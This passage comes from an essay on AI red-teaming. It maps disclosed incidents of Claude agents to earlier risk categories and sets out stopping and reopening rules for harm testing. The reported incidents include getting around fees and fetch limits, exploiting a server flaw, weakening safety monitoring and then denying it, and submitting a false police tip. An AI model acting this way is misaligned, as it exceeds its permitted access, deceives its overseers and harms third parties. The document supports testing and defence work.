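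Most of these behaviours resemble something that developers or outside researchers were already looking for. An unofficial summary of an earlier Anthropic system card, hugobowne's *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, lists "restriction circumvention" among the behaviours that the company monitored, and also mentions tests of reckless tool use. Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, had examined in 2024 whether OpenAI's o1 would disable a system meant to oversee it. The matches in this table are rough:

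| Disclosed behaviour | Closest earlier category | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Getting around a token or a fee to reach data | Restriction circumvention | Close |
| Using shortened web addresses to get past limits on a tool that fetches pages | Restriction circumvention | Close |
| Exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server | Restriction circumvention or cyberattack | Partial |
| Submitting a sensitive form on a real website | Reckless tool use | Loose |
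| Weakening safety monitoring, then denying it | Disabling oversight, dishonesty | Close |

The situations were less familiar than the behaviours. According to *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들* (2026), a Korean account of Anthropic's report, the cases described in detail arose during ordinary tasks, such as searching the web, filling in forms and collecting data. In most of them, Claude could not finish the task as instructed and worked around a restriction instead of stopping. A test that asks an agent to hack a server would not necessarily show what the agent does when some data is available only for a fee.

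Submitting a sensitive form is the best candidate for a harm that nobody had listed. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) describes an automated test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 invented tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carried them out. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating an account, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms in general. On a page about an unsolved murder, the model sent the police a tip falsely claiming to have seen someone matching the description, although the page gave no description. The police said the tip was marked as spam and not passed on for investigation.

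Those instructions listed the obvious dangers of letting software act on the web, and a false tip isn't clearly any of them. But one incomplete sentence is very little evidence of a psychological bias. The writer may have failed to imagine this harm, been in a hurry, or assumed that "destructive" covered it. Anthropic's system card for Haiku 4.5 includes tests of safety when the model acts as an agent, but that heading is too broad to show whether anyone had tested for false reports to the police.

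Anthropic thinks that clearer limits on targets, permitted actions and network access might have prevented some of the failures, but notes that people give agents vague tasks every day. Testers probably also missed the failures because they were rare. According to the summary of the earlier system card, the model circumvented restrictions in less than 0.01% of its outputs. At that rate, a few hundred tests would usually find no cases.

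An incident is most useful to testers when someone turns it into a repeatable test. Anthropic says of its case studies of agents that altered records or mislabelled a transcript that a concrete example lets evaluators measure similar failures. For the police tip, a tester could build imitation websites with forms for a tax office, a hospital and a landlord, then count how often an agent submits something false. The sites should be imitations because a realistic test can do real harm. Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring catches such behaviour.

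### When to stop and when to reopen the list

No test can show that a list of harms is complete, so the organiser needs to decide in advance what will be good enough. She could stop testing when all of these are true:

- Every category has had at least 59 independent tests without a failure, or has failed often enough that more tests would not change what the company does. Categories that include catastrophic harms need a higher minimum and other kinds of evidence.
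- Twenty people who are new to the exercise have each made three attempts on subjects of their own choice, and none has found a new kind of harm.
- No tester has a worry that nobody has followed up.

With the same allowance as before for similar attempts by one person, the newcomers' 60 attempts are equivalent to about 50 independent ones. If none of them finds a new harm, then at 95% confidence no more than about 6% of further attempts by similar people would find one. Because this limit applies only to similar people, the newcomers should differ from the original team as much as possible. Twenty more engineers could easily find nothing new, and the list would be no more complete.

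The list should not be final when testing stops. Before release, the organiser can agree with her managers on what will reopen it, because afterwards everyone will have reasons to explain a report away. The thresholds below are judgement calls, and a company with more users might set them differently.

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| One report of serious harm that fits no category | Reopen the list at once |
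| Three reports of similar minor harm that fit no category | Reopen the list within a week |
| A failure in a known category, reached in a way that no test had tried | Keep the list and add tests of that kind |
| Two testers separately feel that something is wrong but can't name it | Delay release until someone has written and run a test for it |
| A new tool, language or group of users | Repeat the planning session with people who know the new setting |
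| Six months without any of these | Repeat the blank-page step with new people, and check that users can still report problems |

Suppose a man writes that the assistant praised his plan to confront a violent neighbour, and that he ended up in hospital. None of the six categories covers encouraging a reckless plan, so this one letter is enough reason for the organiser to add one. She then has her red-teamers run at least 59 independent tests on the new category and searches earlier conversations for similar advice. If a second letter describes the same thing happening with a landlord, the new category already covers it, and she can just add landlords to the tests.
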